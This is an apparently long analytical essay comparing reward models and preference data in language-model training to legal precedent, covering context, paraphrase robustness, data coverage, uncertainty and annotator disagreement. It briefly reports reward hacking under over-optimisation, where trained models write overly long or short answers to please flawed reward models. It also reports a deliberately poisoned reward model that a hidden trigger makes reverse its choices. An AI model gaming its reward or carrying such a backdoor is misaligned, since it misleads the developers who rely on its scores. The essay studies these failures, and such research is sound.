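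The labels Xiao and Aranguri found caused the model to comply with harmful requests, which is a reason to reject the labels and not a defence of the model's answers. Min and colleagues flagged the 100 labels that did most to make a reward model worse at predicting choices of short answers, but reviewers thought 38 of them were correct and another 15 were ties. Their effect on the model's predictions did not make them bad decisions. A past case can also justify a decision without having caused it, as when a judge finds a case that fully supports her ruling only after she has made up her mind.

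Judging a label good or bad from its influence score also requires an outside standard. Min and colleagues supplied one by choosing short, helpful answers as their comparison. If they had chosen long answers, the method would have flagged different labels. The people who select the comparison pairs decide what counts as a good label, much as OpenAI did when it told contractors which criterion to prioritize.

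A developer could combine attribution with case law grounding by listing the labels that most influenced a score and asking a reviewer to mark which apply to the new case. The result would look much like a citation, but the reward model would give the same score even if the reviewer rejected every label on the list, whereas in case law grounding, choosing different precedents can change the decision.

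## Setting aside a past judgement because the facts differ

A reviewer who finds an old judgement on the same question still has to decide whether it governs the new case. A court can distinguish a precedent that it thinks should not govern its case, but not every difference between the cases justifies doing so.

### What makes a distinction valid

Suppose an anonymous user asks for the maximum adult dose of a strong painkiller. Response A explains that the safe dose depends on weight and other medicines, and refers the user to a pharmacist. Response B gives a figure in one line. The annotator chooses A, and the developer adopts a ruling: when someone asks for the maximum dose of a strong painkiller, prefer the response that refers them to a professional.

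Later, a hospital nurse asks the same question and the model produces the same two responses. A decision-maker who wants to choose B can try to distinguish the first judgement, as a court could distinguish *Donoghue* if the drinker had read a recall notice. The decision-maker must identify a relevant new fact, and the narrower ruling must still produce the old result on the old facts.

The ruling "refer the user to a professional, unless the user is one" meets both requirements. The first user had given no sign of medical training, so A would still win that case. She might reasonably refuse to draw this distinction, though, because an assistant usually can't verify a user's claim to be a nurse.

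Now suppose the second question comes from another anonymous user, and the decision-maker picks B because it is short and direct. B was just as short and direct in the first case, so she is overruling the earlier judgement, because the same reason would have favoured B there too.

She could also point out that the second user wrote on a Tuesday and the first on a Monday. The rule "Refer the user to a professional, except on Tuesdays" relies on a new fact and doesn't change the first result. It fails only because the day of the week doesn't matter, and the formal limits on distinguishing don't require the new fact to be relevant.

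Legal philosophers have proposed further limits on when a court may distinguish a precedent. One proposal, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy links to Joseph Raz, would allow only the changes that the earlier court would have made if it had faced the new facts. Schauer suggests a presumption against distinguishing. The encyclopedia objects that courts observe neither restriction, and often distinguish precedents without asking what the earlier judges would have thought.

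Lamond, who wrote the entry, prefers a different test. The later court must treat the earlier decision as correct, then ask whether the new fact makes the case against that result stronger than it was on the old facts. A nurse's training strengthens the case for B, but the day being Tuesday does not. This test binds even a decision-maker who thinks B should have won from the start. But she then has to judge how much extra weight it takes to overcome a decision she considers wrong. Larry Alexander, who would abolish distinguishing, doubts that people can generally make such comparisons.

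### Whether reward models respond to changed facts

A reward model scores each response together with its prompt, so it can in principle score A higher for the anonymous user and B higher for the nurse. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example, in which the better answer to a medical question depends on whether the user is a doctor.

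The test of this ability uses more than 20,000 examples, written by GPT-4 Turbo and arranged in pairs. Both examples in a pair have the same prompt and the same two responses, but they describe different situations, and the response that is better in one is worse in the other. In one pair, a student wants an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The better opening covers vitamins and the history of the topping if the essay is for a nutrition class, but sales if it is for a business competition.

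Without the description of the situation, every model scored about 50%, as the design ensures. With it, two ordinary reward models picked the right response 75% and 77% of the time, and GPT-4 Turbo did so 75% of the time. People agreed with the intended answers in 95% of a small sample. The researchers then fine-tuned one of the reward models on about 34,000 examples, many of them from these pairs, and its accuracy rose from 75% to 96%. This shows that a reward model can learn to reverse a preference when the facts change. On another team's examples, its accuracy rose less, from 68% to 79%, so some of what it learned was probably specific to how GPT-4 Turbo wrote the pairs.

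Pitis and colleagues also found that models sometimes ignore the context. They added an instruction to ordinary prompts saying that the user wanted bad examples and that poor responses should get higher ratings. One reward model, UltraRM, still agreed with the original human choice 72% of the time, only slightly less than the 77% without the instruction.

The researchers separate two ways of going wrong. Let the gap be A's score minus B's. If the user is a nurse but the model assumes someone else, then:

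error in the gap ≤ |true gap for a nurse − model's gap for a nurse| + |model's gap for a nurse − model's gap for the assumed user|

Suppose the true gap for a nurse is −2, so B is clearly better. The model would give −1.5 if it treated the user as a nurse, but it treats the user as an anonymous member of the public and gives +2. Of the total error of 4, 0.5 comes from its estimate of what nurses need and 3.5 from treating the user as a member of the public. Stating the user's job in the prompt can remove the second error, provided the model uses that information.

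Newer reward models still often get this wrong. For *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) wrote four responses in different styles to each of 1,097 questions, then wrote a prompt to suit each response. For example, the terse, formal response suits a request for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, while the chatty one suits a request for an explanation to use in a safety workshop for teenagers. The best of 24 reward models picked the right response out of two 70% of the time (guessing would score 50%) and out of four 49% of the time (guessing would score 25%). The test is mostly about style, so it may not show how well the same models handle a difference like the nurse's training.

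Another line of research changes the responses and keeps the prompt fixed. Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, start with two responses that a reward model has ranked. They have GPT-4o make the winning response worse, or the losing one better, in one of 15 respects, such as correctness, clarity or harmlessness. If the ranking then flips, that respect influenced it. Lawyers do something similar when they ask which fact would have changed a court's ruling.

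In one example, a user wants private information linked to a phone number. Two small reward models, which differed only in their training data, both preferred the response that withheld it. The first switched to the other response when GPT-4o made the refusal less appropriate in tone, less relevant or less assertive. The second, which had trained on Anthropic's harmlessness data, switched only when GPT-4o changed how the refusal handled sensitive content or how informative it was. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the second model had a more trustworthy basis for its choice. Checking the models against the original label could not have shown this difference, since both agreed with it.

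The method also found differences that changed scores in the wrong direction. When a user asked about betting on dog fights, making the refusal disrespectful or adding false information raised its score. Reward models with 8 billion parameters also gave higher scores to some disrespectful versions. Contrastive explanations can therefore show which differences change a reward model's choice, but someone still has to judge whether those differences are good reasons for it.

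Even a reward model that treats the nurse correctly can lose the old result on the old facts. A toy model might give A a lead of 1 over B for every user and add a nurse weight, initially zero, to that lead when the user is a nurse. The model then gives A a 73% chance of being chosen, whether or not the user is a nurse. Suppose an annotator chooses B for a nurse, and the model trains on that label with one step of size 1. Both the general lead and the nurse weight fall by 0.73, because both contributed to the prediction.

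The model now gives B a 61% chance when the user is a nurse, which is an improvement. But the chance it gives A when the user is anonymous has dropped from 73% to 57%. After a second label for B from a nurse's case, that chance drops to 47%, so the model now prefers B for anonymous users too. Two exceptions have reversed the first judgement without anyone reconsidering it. Developers can prevent this if they have collected labels from cases with both kinds of user and train on both, since the toy model has enough weights to fit them.

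### When only the wording changes

If a judge ruled for one driver and against another only because one lawyer wrote "car" and the other wrote "automobile", people could object without a theory of precedent. Like cases should be treated alike. People can disagree about which cases are alike, but two cases whose descriptions mean the same thing are as alike as cases can be.

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, tested whether reward models follow this principle. They altered pairs from RewardBench in 28 ways that should leave the better response better. For example, "Name two animal species that live in the ocean" became "Identify two species of animals that inhabit the sea", with both responses reworded too. Ten of the highest-ranked reward models all lost accuracy, and on some alterations they did worse than guessing. The model that was originally the most accurate of its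 type was no longer the most accurate on 18 of the 28 alterations.

The researchers also trained a standard reward model of their own on NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 data:

| RewardBench category | Accuracy on original pairs | Accuracy on altered pairs | Points lost from paraphrasing alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 5.0 |
| Chat-Hard | 70.6% | 54.1% | 6.6 |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 11.8 |
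| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 4.9 |

The drop in accuracy after paraphrasing is the fairest measure, because some of the other alterations are meant to trick the models, such as adding the comment "bad" after every line of correct code. This drop understates how often a model's choice changed, since a pair that went from wrong to right cancels out one that went from right to wrong. However, a language model wrote the paraphrases, and a few may have altered the meaning. People's choices can also depend on wording, and *reWordBench* does not compare the models with annotators.

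Such failures can come from relying on formatting. In RewardBench's mathematics problems, the correct solution always puts its final answer in a box, and the wrong one always puts it under a heading. When researchers swapped the two formats, one leading reward model's accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%. Part of its success had therefore depended on a formatting difference, which would not justify a court in deciding two cases differently.

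Developers can train against the problem. Wu and colleagues paraphrased each training response and added a penalty for scoring the two versions differently:

loss = (score − annotators' rating)² + α × (score − score of the paraphrase)²

A larger α penalizes a difference between the two scores more heavily. With α set to 10, the loss of accuracy on altered pairs fell from 15.3 points to 7.9 in Chat and from 20.7 to 15.8 in Reasoning, so training on paraphrases also helped with alterations the model had never seen. But accuracy on the original Chat pairs fell by about three points, and the model was hardly any steadier on paraphrased Chat-Hard pairs than before. The formula penalizes treating like cases differently but does not forbid it.

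Later tests have found similar weaknesses. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) covers models that judge whether a robot has done its task. Many general-purpose models changed their verdict on the same performance when testers reworded the task, while models trained specifically to give rewards were much steadier. Some models were accurate on average but still reversed themselves on equivalent instructions, so a good accuracy score does not rule the problem out. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which a deliberately poisoned reward model reversed 92.5% of its correct choices once testers inserted its hidden trigger.

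Ordinary preference data does little to teach a model which differences matter, because each prompt is usually about something different from the last. When Pitis and colleagues began their work, they knew of no open dataset in which context strongly determined the preferred response. One earlier dataset supplied context, but GPT-4 Turbo chose correctly 85.4% of the time without it and 86.0% with it, so a model could learn almost everything in that dataset while ignoring the context.

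The label on the anonymous user's question isn't enough to distinguish it from the nurse's. Someone also has to give an annotator the nurse's question, preferably with everything else unchanged. The case-based proposal from the University of Washington deliberately generates versions of a case that differ in one respect, such as the user's age, but somebody still has to choose which respect to vary.

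### Which differences count

The nurse and the anonymous user differ in more than their training. One may have written a longer message, used the drug's generic name, or said please. Suppose a collection contains both cases, with A chosen for the anonymous user and B for the nurse. These choices are consistent with trusting medical professionals, trusting anyone who mentions a job, and trusting anyone who uses clinical vocabulary. A reader could understand both cases and still not know which of these rules to apply to a vet, or to a worried parent who has looked up the right terms.

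The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described a father who takes off his hat in church as an example to his son. The boy cannot tell from the example alone whether it matters which hand he uses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that likeness depends on the question, since knives are like guns if the question is about weapons but like teaspoons if it is about cutlery.

Sunstein defends reasoning by analogy but accepts that it needs criteria for relevant similarity, which it cannot supply itself. In a passage that Caputo quotes, he writes that analogy is "dependent on an apparatus that it is unable to produce". Caputo applies this to case-based alignment, where developers cannot fully predict how a model will decide a new case if they do not know which similarities it will extrapolate from, however carefully they chose the old cases. Critics make much the same complaint about reward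 models.

One remedy is to let experts name the facts that matter, as the Washington team did. Caputo thinks this builds the experts' biases into the collection and leaves out groups who would have named other facts. Ten yes-or-no facts also give a single starting case 1,024 versions, and Caputo considers it impracticable to cover nearly every possibility. He would rather have a language model vary the cases freely and let the public judge the results, so that the relevant differences emerge over time.

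But a model that varies cases freely still has to choose what to vary, and its training will influence that choice. Caputo objects to broad constitutional principles on similar grounds, because an instruction to do what is "good for humanity" leaves the AI to fill in the meaning from its pretraining data. His proposal adds public judgement afterwards, which could expose a difference that the model had wrongly treated as important but would not expose one that the model had left out of its variations.

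Caputo also mentions mathematical measures of similarity, which compare the features two cases share with those they don't. These measures would make the comparison explicit, but someone has to list the features and decide how much each one counts.

Another way to choose which differences are relevant is to appeal to a higher principle. For Dworkin, a practice gets its meaning from the value it serves. A boy who knows that men take off their hats in church to show respect can work out that he may use either hand. In the painkiller case, a principle of preventing harm explains why medical training matters and politeness doesn't. But a principle of respecting people's choices might imply that the anonymous user should have been given the figure in the first place, so someone still has to decide which principle governs the case.

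Sunstein distrusts principles that are too general. His example is *Buck v. Bell* (1927), in which the US Supreme Court allowed a state to sterilise a woman against her will. Justice Holmes supported the decision with an analogy to compulsory vaccination. Sunstein objects that Holmes was really reasoning from a very broad idea of public welfare, and did not test it against narrower principles that would have explained the earlier cases equally well. He would give priority to firm judgements about particular cases and to modest principles that fit them. In later work, though, he concedes that someone reasoning by analogy has to decide which principle "is actually better". Caputo concludes that principles and cases depend on each other, because cases make a vague principle more definite and principles help show which features of the cases count.

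Reasons attached to individual cases help show which differences matter, and they require less theory. Suppose the annotator in the painkiller case had written that a member of the public may not know how to adjust a dose for weight and other medicines. A nurse probably does know, so her training is a relevant difference, and her vocabulary matters only as evidence of that training. If the annotator had instead written that doses near the limit are too unpredictable for anyone to rely on a single figure, the nurse's training would make little difference.

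The reason recorded for a past judgement cannot cover every fact that might matter in a later case. A new fact may outweigh that reason even though the reason still holds. For example, an anonymous user may be asking because someone has already taken too many tablets. Misuse is still a worry, but getting help quickly now matters most. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that courts also distinguish precedents on grounds like this, so the earlier court's reasoning does not limit which differences can count.

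The dataset of reversed preferences gives some evidence that stated reasons help models too. A second version replaces each situation with one sentence about what the response should do, such as that it should consider the economic impact of pineapple on pizza. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy rose from 75% with the situations to 90% with these sentences, and one ordinary reward model's rose from 75% to 87%. The sentences make the task easier partly because some of them nearly describe the winning response. But people scored 95% with the situations and 97% with the sentences, so they could usually work out what mattered from the situation alone. A collection of cases meant for models may therefore need to spell out reasons that a human reader would infer from the facts.

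## Seeing which situations have been judged

Sometimes there is no past judgement to follow or set aside. Suppose a client wants to sue over a contaminated drink, but she drank it after reading a recall notice. Her lawyer searches the reported cases and finds that no court has decided the point, making it what lawyers call a question of first impression. Knowing this, the lawyer can tell the client that the outcome is hard to predict, and perhaps advise her to settle.

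A reward model's score doesn't show how many similar examples annotators labeled. A prediction of 50% can mean that they compared thousands of similar pairs and split evenly, or that they never saw anything similar. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison by researchers at ETH Zurich of ways to measure a reward model's uncertainty, points out that standard reward models don't account for uncertainty from limited data.

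### Which prompts annotators see

The choice of prompts determines which topics the training covers, as Lambert explains in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook. He considers preference data sparse for the complexity it has to represent. NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference, from 2025, is one of the few datasets with a published breakdown. Wang and colleagues took its prompts from two collections of conversations with ChatGPT:

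| Part of the dataset | Pairs | Share | Source and last date of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | 46.0% | WildChat, April 2024 |
| Code | 8,857 | 21.9% | ShareGPT, April 2023 |
| Languages other than English | 8,063 | 19.9% | ShareGPT, April 2023 |
| Science and technology | 4,918 | 12.2% | WildChat, April 2024 |

Coverage within these parts is uneven. Python accounts for 38.2% of the code pairs, or about 3,400, and the scripting language Bash for 1.0%, or about 90. The multilingual part covers 13 languages, which do not include Arabic, Hindi or Swahili. Chinese makes up 30.2% of that part and Indonesian 2.1%.

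Wang and colleagues also deliberately left out some cases. They removed profanity, harmful or illegal content, stereotypes and personal information. They dropped every pair for which an annotator had said that neither response was valid, and every pair on which annotators still disagreed strongly after the researchers had set aside outlying votes. These steps make sense for collecting clean data about helpfulness, but they leave the dataset with little on dangerous requests and contested questions, where a developer would most want precedents.

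Thin coverage does not always lead to bad scores. NVIDIA's leading conventional reward model did very well on RM-Bench's safety questions, although its training data left out unsafe prompts. It probably did well because NVIDIA built it on a Llama model that Meta had already trained to handle such requests. But it took a separate test to discover that the model did well on safety.

Anyone can download a published preference dataset, such as HelpSteer3-Preference, and search its prompts to check whether annotators have compared answers to a question like theirs. But users have to do the search themselves, and for most commercial models they can't, because the preference data is private.

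### Training towards answers nobody has judged

Reinforcement learning changes how the model writes and can favour kinds of response that no annotator has seen, even to familiar prompts. Generating many responses and keeping the one with the highest score has a similar effect. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) explains that this selection is open to reward hacking if the reward model is accurate only on typical responses.

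Over-optimisation means pushing so hard for a higher score that the real quality of the responses stops improving or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the classic measurement at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Paying people to judge every stage would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model instead to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of these pairs, optimised responses against the smaller models, and scored the results with the large one. The large model's scores rose at first and then fell.

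When the method was to pick the best of n responses, this formula fitted the large model's scores:

quality gained = a × d − b × d², where d² = log n − (n − 1)/n

In this formula, d measures how far the selected responses are from what the language model would normally write. The benefit of selecting depends on a, and the harm, which grows faster than the benefit as d increases, depends on b. With made-up values of a = 1 and b = 0.2, picking the best of 16 responses gains 0.99 and picking the best of 1,000 gains 1.25. Picking the best of 60,000 gains only 1.16, so the extra searching makes the result worse. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 responses, then tested its predictions on as many as 60,000.

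They think the decline comes mainly from responses leaving the range the reward model was trained on. For example, if a reward model has learned to reward length, optimisation can produce answers far longer than any in the data, at lengths where longer answers are no longer better. Gao and colleagues had seen optimised models write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones. DPO has the same problem, although it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that a formula from the 2022 study also fits DPO and similar methods, and that correcting for length did not fix the over-optimisation.

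More labels helped in the 2022 experiments, but Gao and colleagues found no neat rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, have since proposed one:

achievable gain ∝ √min(log M, K)

M is the number of comparisons, and K is how far the developer lets the model move from its starting point (the equivalent of d² above). Further training still helps while K is smaller than log M. Once log M is smaller, the number of comparisons limits how much the model can improve. Going from 1,000 comparisons to 1,000,000 doubles log M, which raises that limit by a factor of √2, or about 41%.

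The logarithm comes from treating training as a search for the best response in a large pool, where quality follows a bell curve. The quality of the best of N random draws grows only with the square root of log N. M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, and in this theory they provide no information about any other response, so the best guess for its quality is the average.

That assumption is too pessimistic about real reward models, which do learn something about responses similar to those in the data. Even so, the rule explained 97 to 99% of the variation in experiments. Aouad and colleagues used up to 300,000 comparisons on 1,000 prompts from Arena, labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. As in the 2022 study, no people judged the results, so neither experiment includes annotators' mistakes.

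Developers can limit the damage by stopping early. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the usual penalty for drifting had roughly the same effect. Developers can also have annotators judge the model's new responses and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues estimate that covering the same distance in k rounds, each with fresh labels, raises the final quality by an amount proportional to log k. Lambert counts 14 stages of data collection for Meta's Llama 2. The common law grows in a similar way, as new kinds of dispute reach the courts. In RLHF, however, annotators judge new answers to prompts the developers have already chosen, so fresh labels don't add subjects that those prompts leave out.

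### Reward models that report doubt

A defender of reward models can reply that the missing notice can be fixed. Developers can train several reward models, called an ensemble, on the same labels and treat disagreement between them as a warning.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Helping or Herding?*. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models, five from each of five pretraining runs. The models differed only in their random starting points, and they were almost equally accurate on ordinary test pairs. The largest ones trained on Anthropic's helpfulness data averaged 69.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. But when two models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 responses, their top-scoring responses differed more than half the time. Disagreement grew during reinforcement learning, as the language model's responses moved away from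 the data.

An ensemble can use this disagreement to lower a score. Suppose two reward models give response A scores of 4 and 0, and both give response B a score of 1.5. On average A wins, by 2 to 1.5. If the developer subtracts the standard deviation, A drops to −0.83 and B stays at 1.5. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that averaging, taking the worst score and penalising disagreement are all limits or approximations of one formula:

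adjusted score = −β × log(average of e^(−r/β))

A small β gives nearly the worst score, and a large β gives nearly the average. With β = 1, A gets 0.67 and B still gets 1.5.

Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles of five reward models did better than single models, especially when the members came from different pretraining runs. The ensembles did not eliminate reward hacking, because the members often made the same mistake. In one example, every member gave a good score to a wordy reply that did not answer the question. Language models trained against ensembles still wrote summaries that were too short when the goal was factual accuracy and too wordy when the goal was general quality.

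Agreement within an ensemble therefore does not show that annotators have judged a question. The two toy reward models in the ibuprofen example both preferred A in 40 combinations that the label had not settled, even on the result model. Disagreement is also an imperfect sign that a response is far from the training data. *Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) reports a small experiment with three versions of one model, in which disagreement rose even as responses moved closer to the training data.

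Another method in the *RewardUQ* comparison comes closer to searching for precedents. It describes each response by a list of features taken from a language model and records how much each feature varied within the training pairs. For a single feature, the uncertainty is:

uncertainty = size of the feature / √(sum of squared differences in the training pairs + λ)

where λ is a small starting value, here 1. Suppose that in 99 pairs one response was longer by one unit, but that no pair differed in whether the responses cited a law. A unit of length then adds an uncertainty of 1/√100 = 0.1. Citing a law adds 1/√1 = 1, which is ten times as much and amounts to a warning that annotators have never compared responses on this point.

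This warning works only for features that the language model represents. If it represents questions about child users and adult users in the same way, plenty of data on adults will lower the reward model's estimated uncertainty about children too. The researchers found that no method consistently did best. They attribute the diminishing returns from larger models to overconfidence, and they did not test the methods in reinforcement learning.

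Still, developers could use the estimates to direct annotators to the situations where another label would teach the model most, and *RewardUQ* cites several studies that use them this way. But the estimates usually don't include a description of the open question. A lawyer can report that no court has decided whether a recall notice defeats a claim, while a developer who has only an uncertainty of 1 has little to discuss with anyone outside the company.

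### A repository of questions about legal advice

*Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the University of Washington proposal, starts with 33 questions about legal advice, many of them from the Reddit forum r/legaladvice. In one, the owner of a mobile game company with millions of users across the United States asks what the company's legal strategy should be. The games are free, but the company sells extras inside them, shows advertisements, and collects and sells user data, as its terms of service disclose.

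In August 2023 the researchers held six online workshops with 20 legal experts, mostly practising lawyers from the United States and Britain. The experts considered five types of response:

- a warning that the question may break the AI's content policy
- a refusal that tells the user to consult a professional
- general advice without specific facts
- a specific answer that names relevant laws
- a follow-up question, such as whether the game is meant for children

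The experts said which types they would be happy for a member of the public to receive, and which facts affected their answer. For the mobile game, those facts included where the company operates, what data it collects, whether advertisers also collect data, whether children play, and how the company words its terms of service.

GPT-4 then wrote new versions of the question by changing one fact at a time. In one version the advertisers collect no data, in another they collect it separately, and in a third they collect it and share it with the company. Members of the public were to rate each of the five responses to a case from 1 to 5 for appropriateness, possible harm to themselves, and possible harm to others who ask the same question. They could also edit a confusing case before anyone judged it.

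Because people rate each response separately, a case can end with several acceptable responses or with none, which a preference label cannot record.

If a new question has no close precedent in the repository, Feng and colleagues want to add it as a case for people to judge. They do not specify how close a precedent must be, and they were still looking for a way to measure when a repository has enough cases and judgements.

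When Caputo wrote about the approach in the spring of 2024, nobody had used it to train or align a language model. The University of Washington team's undated website describes the public ratings as a pilot whose results are still to come, and lists retrieving cases for a model as future work. Chen and Zhang, who both worked on the repository, tested retrieval in case law grounding, but with moderation decisions and toxicity ratings.

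Their system shows that keeping readable cases is not enough to reveal a gap. A decision-maker who rejects all 15 retrieved cases has found a question of first impression, but the system adopts the outcome of the most similar case anyway, so its final decision looks the same as one based on good precedents. Someone has to check the record to see that the decision-maker rejected every case, though even that is more than a reward model offers.

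### Gaps that a list of facts can hide

Suppose each of the five facts in the mobile-game case can take three values, as the advertisers' role did. The question then has 3^5 = 243 possible versions, but changing one fact at a time produces only 15. None of those 15 need describe a game with many young players whose advertisers also share data, and that combination might worry a lawyer more than either fact alone. A developer who lays out the 15 in a table and sees that people have judged all three versions of the advertisers' role could wrongly conclude that the repository covers the subject. People who edit the cases may add some of the missing combinations, but only if they think of them.

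The table also omits any fact that nobody listed. The five published facts do not include whether a regulator is already investigating the company, which could easily change what an assistant should tell its owner. Even a repository with all 243 versions would have no blank entry to show that this fact was left out. The uncertainty method has the same weakness when a language model fails to represent a difference, but with a written list of facts, an outsider can at least notice what is missing and object.

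In a lawsuit, each side's lawyer has a strong reason to look for precedents and facts that the other side's lawyer missed. Neither RLHF nor a case repository has this advantage. In a case repository, much of that work is left to whoever attends the workshops.

The repository's more obvious weakness is its small size. If all 33 starting questions had five facts with three values each, it would hold 33 + 33 × 15 = 528 cases. HelpSteer3-Preference has about 77 times as many pairs. The comparison is a little unfair, since 16 versions of one question about mobile games may cover that subject better than a general dataset. But a deployed assistant gets questions on every subject, and a repository for each would need its own experts. Feng and colleagues were beginning to recruit experts for mental health and medicine. Even a large collection of such repositories would leave most requests without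 a close precedent, and the model would still depend on its general training to answer those.

### Mapping what people have judged

Developers can also look for gaps in material they already have. *Policy Maps* (Lam, Bigham and colleagues, 2024) describes Policy Projector, a tool built at Apple for this purpose. It takes any set of prompts and responses and shows each one as a dot, with similar ones close together. Users group the dots into concepts, such as "medical advice", and write if-then rules about them. A cluster of dots that no rule covers is a possible gap. In the paper's example, a designer notices that no rule covers a cluster about disputed territories and writes one that keeps the model neutral.

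Twelve of Apple's AI safety staff tried the map on 400 emails and texts, each with a summary written by a language model. When they had only a written list of harm categories, four found nothing missing. With the map, all twelve found possible gaps. One person wrote a rule against blocking threats of violence, because someone whose messages are being summarised needs to know about a threat. The study had no control group, and everyone used the list before the map, so some of the improvement may have come from having longer to think.

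The tool can also suggest concepts that the user's list lacks. To test this, Lam and colleagues took conversations that people had labelled with 18 types of harm and hid eight of the types. A single run recovered 40% of the hidden types on average, and three runs together recovered 72.5%. The types it repeatedly missed included "adult content", even though the dataset contained examples. If such a tool finds no missing concepts, that is therefore only weak evidence that the list is complete.

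Lam and colleagues classify RLHF as a case-based approach, alongside case law grounding, and their tool does not require explicit case law. One participant wanted to use the map to check that there was enough training data around each policy. NVIDIA could do the same with HelpSteer3-Preference, and the map would show a dense area of Python questions and a sparse one for Bash. It would not show the unsafe requests that NVIDIA removed before publication, because such a map plots only the cases kept in the dataset.

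## Disagreement among annotators and consistency among courts

Ghafouri and colleagues report that developers commonly filter out pairs on which annotators disagree, as NVIDIA did, or give them less weight. Preference datasets therefore tend to show more agreement than there was among the annotators. A court, by contrast, has to decide a case even when its judges are split, and later courts have to reconcile that decision with all the others.

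### How often annotators disagree

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early OpenAI project, the researchers made the same choice as their hired labelers 38% of the time on a sentiment task and 46% of the time on summaries. Guessing would have produced 25% agreement on either task. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), labelers compared two summaries at a time and agreed with each other 72% of the time, while the researchers agreed among themselves 73% of the time.

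For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues measured 72.6% agreement among the contractors who produced the training data. A separate group who had never taken the screening test agreed 77.3% of the time, so the screening probably did not produce the agreement. Agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers was well below both, at 63%.

Two people who choose at random between two responses agree half the time. If 84% of annotators preferred one response in every pair, two of them would agree 0.84² + 0.16² = 73% of the time. But annotators who were unanimous on 46% of pairs and evenly split on the rest would also agree 73% of the time. An agreement rate therefore can't show whether disagreement is spread evenly across pairs or concentrated in the hard ones.

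Agreement also depends on the question annotators are asked. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 61.65% of the time when they judged helpfulness and safety together. When they judged the two separately, agreement rose to 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, so some of the disagreement had been about how to weigh one against the other. The students who labelled data for *RMB* (2024) agreed 70% of the time on helpfulness and 86% on harmlessness.

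*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026) measured whether annotators agree with themselves, which none of these figures shows. People compared pairs of answers to their own ChatGPT queries, one written with access to their personal information and one without. Ten of them judged 75 of the pairs again three days later and preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called the response much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, but these people were judging answers written for them, so lack of interest or knowledge probably doesn't explain the inconsistency.

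People may be more consistent when they describe responses than when they choose between them. Annotators for *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. When they saw a pair again in reverse order, every rating was within one point of the original, but that is a looser test than choosing the same response twice. Two different annotators came within one point of each other in 78 to 84% of comparisons.

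Average preferences can be stable even when individual choices are not. *LLMAdBench* (2026) covers people's preferences about where advertisements appear in a model's answers. The researchers repeatedly split the labels into random halves and estimated the preferences from each half. The two sets of estimates matched closely, with a reliability of about 0.97. A developer who only wants to predict the average can therefore use labels from people who often disagree, but the average doesn't explain why they disagreed.

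### Why annotators disagree

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets with several labels per pair. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators preferred different responses and at least one annotator's preference was more than slight. By this definition, 39% of pairs diverged in MultiPref, which has four annotators per pair, and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers then read samples of the diverging pairs and recorded the likely causes, allowing more than one per pair.

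| Likely cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for example in poems | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Two refusals in different styles | 20% | 0% |

In one pair, a user asks whether a gold or silver necklace is the better gift, and the responses are 356 and 53 words long. In another, the user writes "Pretend you are a postgresql server". One response describes such a server, and the other starts acting as one.

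Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes. Their evidence has the same weakness as other attempts to infer reasons from labels, because the annotators did not supply the causes themselves. Three of the researchers classified the same pairs independently and agreed only moderately. Still, the disagreement about the necklaces is hard to explain as a mistake.

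Some of the disagreement is between groups of annotators. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people born in 75 countries talk with 21 language models and rate the replies. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants from the United States than it did overall. A small Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia, and a small Mistral model ranked seven places higher in Africa.

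The groups also discussed different topics, which could explain some of the difference in their preferences. But preferences still differed among people who had asked practically the same question, such as seven religious and seven non-religious participants who asked whether God exists. Some of the variation in the rankings is probably chance, since even random groups of 100 people ranked the models quite differently.

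No model satisfied a majority. The most popular one in the representative US sample had a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite when shown alongside three others. Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting 100 people pick a model for everyone. When all 100 were white, their choice suited the US sample slightly better on average than a representative group's choice did, but it suited non-white participants worse.

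### Labels from people with no settled view

Annotators may also disagree because they are answering without having an opinion. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that on several issues, people who answered the same question months apart gave nearly unrelated answers.

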